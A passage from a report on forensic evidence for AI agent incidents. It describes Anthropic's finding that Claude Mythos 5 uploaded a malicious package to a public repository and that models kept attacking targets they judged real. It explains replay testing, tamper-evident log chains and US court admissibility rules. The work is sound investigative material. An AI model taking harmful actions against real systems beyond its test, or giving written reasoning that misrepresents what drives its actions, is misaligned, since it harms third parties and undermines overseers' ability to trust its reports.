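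Anthropic also corrected its explanation of why the models attacked real systems. In July, it had concluded that they did so because they believed they were in a simulation, as their written reasoning often stated. In September, it withdrew that conclusion as too strong. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Researchers later showed each tool result from that incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

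Anthropic also restarted the run from chosen points with edited evidence, a method it calls resampling. When it added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model acted outside the test in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. When one line of output stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one. This is good evidence that the stated belief wasn't causing the behaviour, but the restarted runs used simulated tool results and kept the model's earlier actions.

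Another model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it continued in most replays. An investigator with only a replay would probably have concluded that the model never stopped, which is why the original transcript matters.

### Whether tamper evidence would have helped

None of the public disputes in these cases was about an altered log. Complete records and better fields would have resolved more of the open questions about the environment and the policy decision at Replit, the token's scope and the agent's identity at PocketOS, and the full list of runs at Anthropic.

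But these cases became public partly because someone admitted what had happened. If an operator quietly edited an ordinary log, there would be no dispute to study. Tamper evidence also matters more when one organisation writes the records, searches them and publishes the conclusions, as Anthropic did. The company agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff. If METR had held chain heads since January, it could have checked that nobody had edited the transcripts before handing them over, but not that the list was complete.

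### Custody and evidence in court

If the customer sues in an American federal court, whichever side offers the ledger as evidence must first show that it is what they say it is. Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by comparing hashes, without appearing as a witness. The hashes that the investigator noted on 12 November serve this purpose. An ordinary log can qualify as well as a chained one, because the rule concerns only whether the copy matches the data at the time of copying. The anchor helps show that the records weren't altered before then. Neither the certification nor the anchor proves that the contents are true, and the other side can still object to them as hearsay or argue that the harness was unreliable.

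Expert opinions may also have to meet the standard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which Pustozerova and colleagues cite among the possible requirements for incident evidence. Under this Supreme Court decision, judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested and how often it goes wrong. Checking a hash chain should meet the standard easily, but an opinion based on replays of a model would be harder to defend.

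Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect investigators who can see only inputs and outputs to have the most trouble getting evidence admitted, partly because a provider can update a model without telling anyone. The model that proposed the delete may no longer be available by the time of a trial. The court would then depend on the provider to confirm which version answered the firm's harness at 14:03, and the researchers list how to prove this reliably as an open problem.
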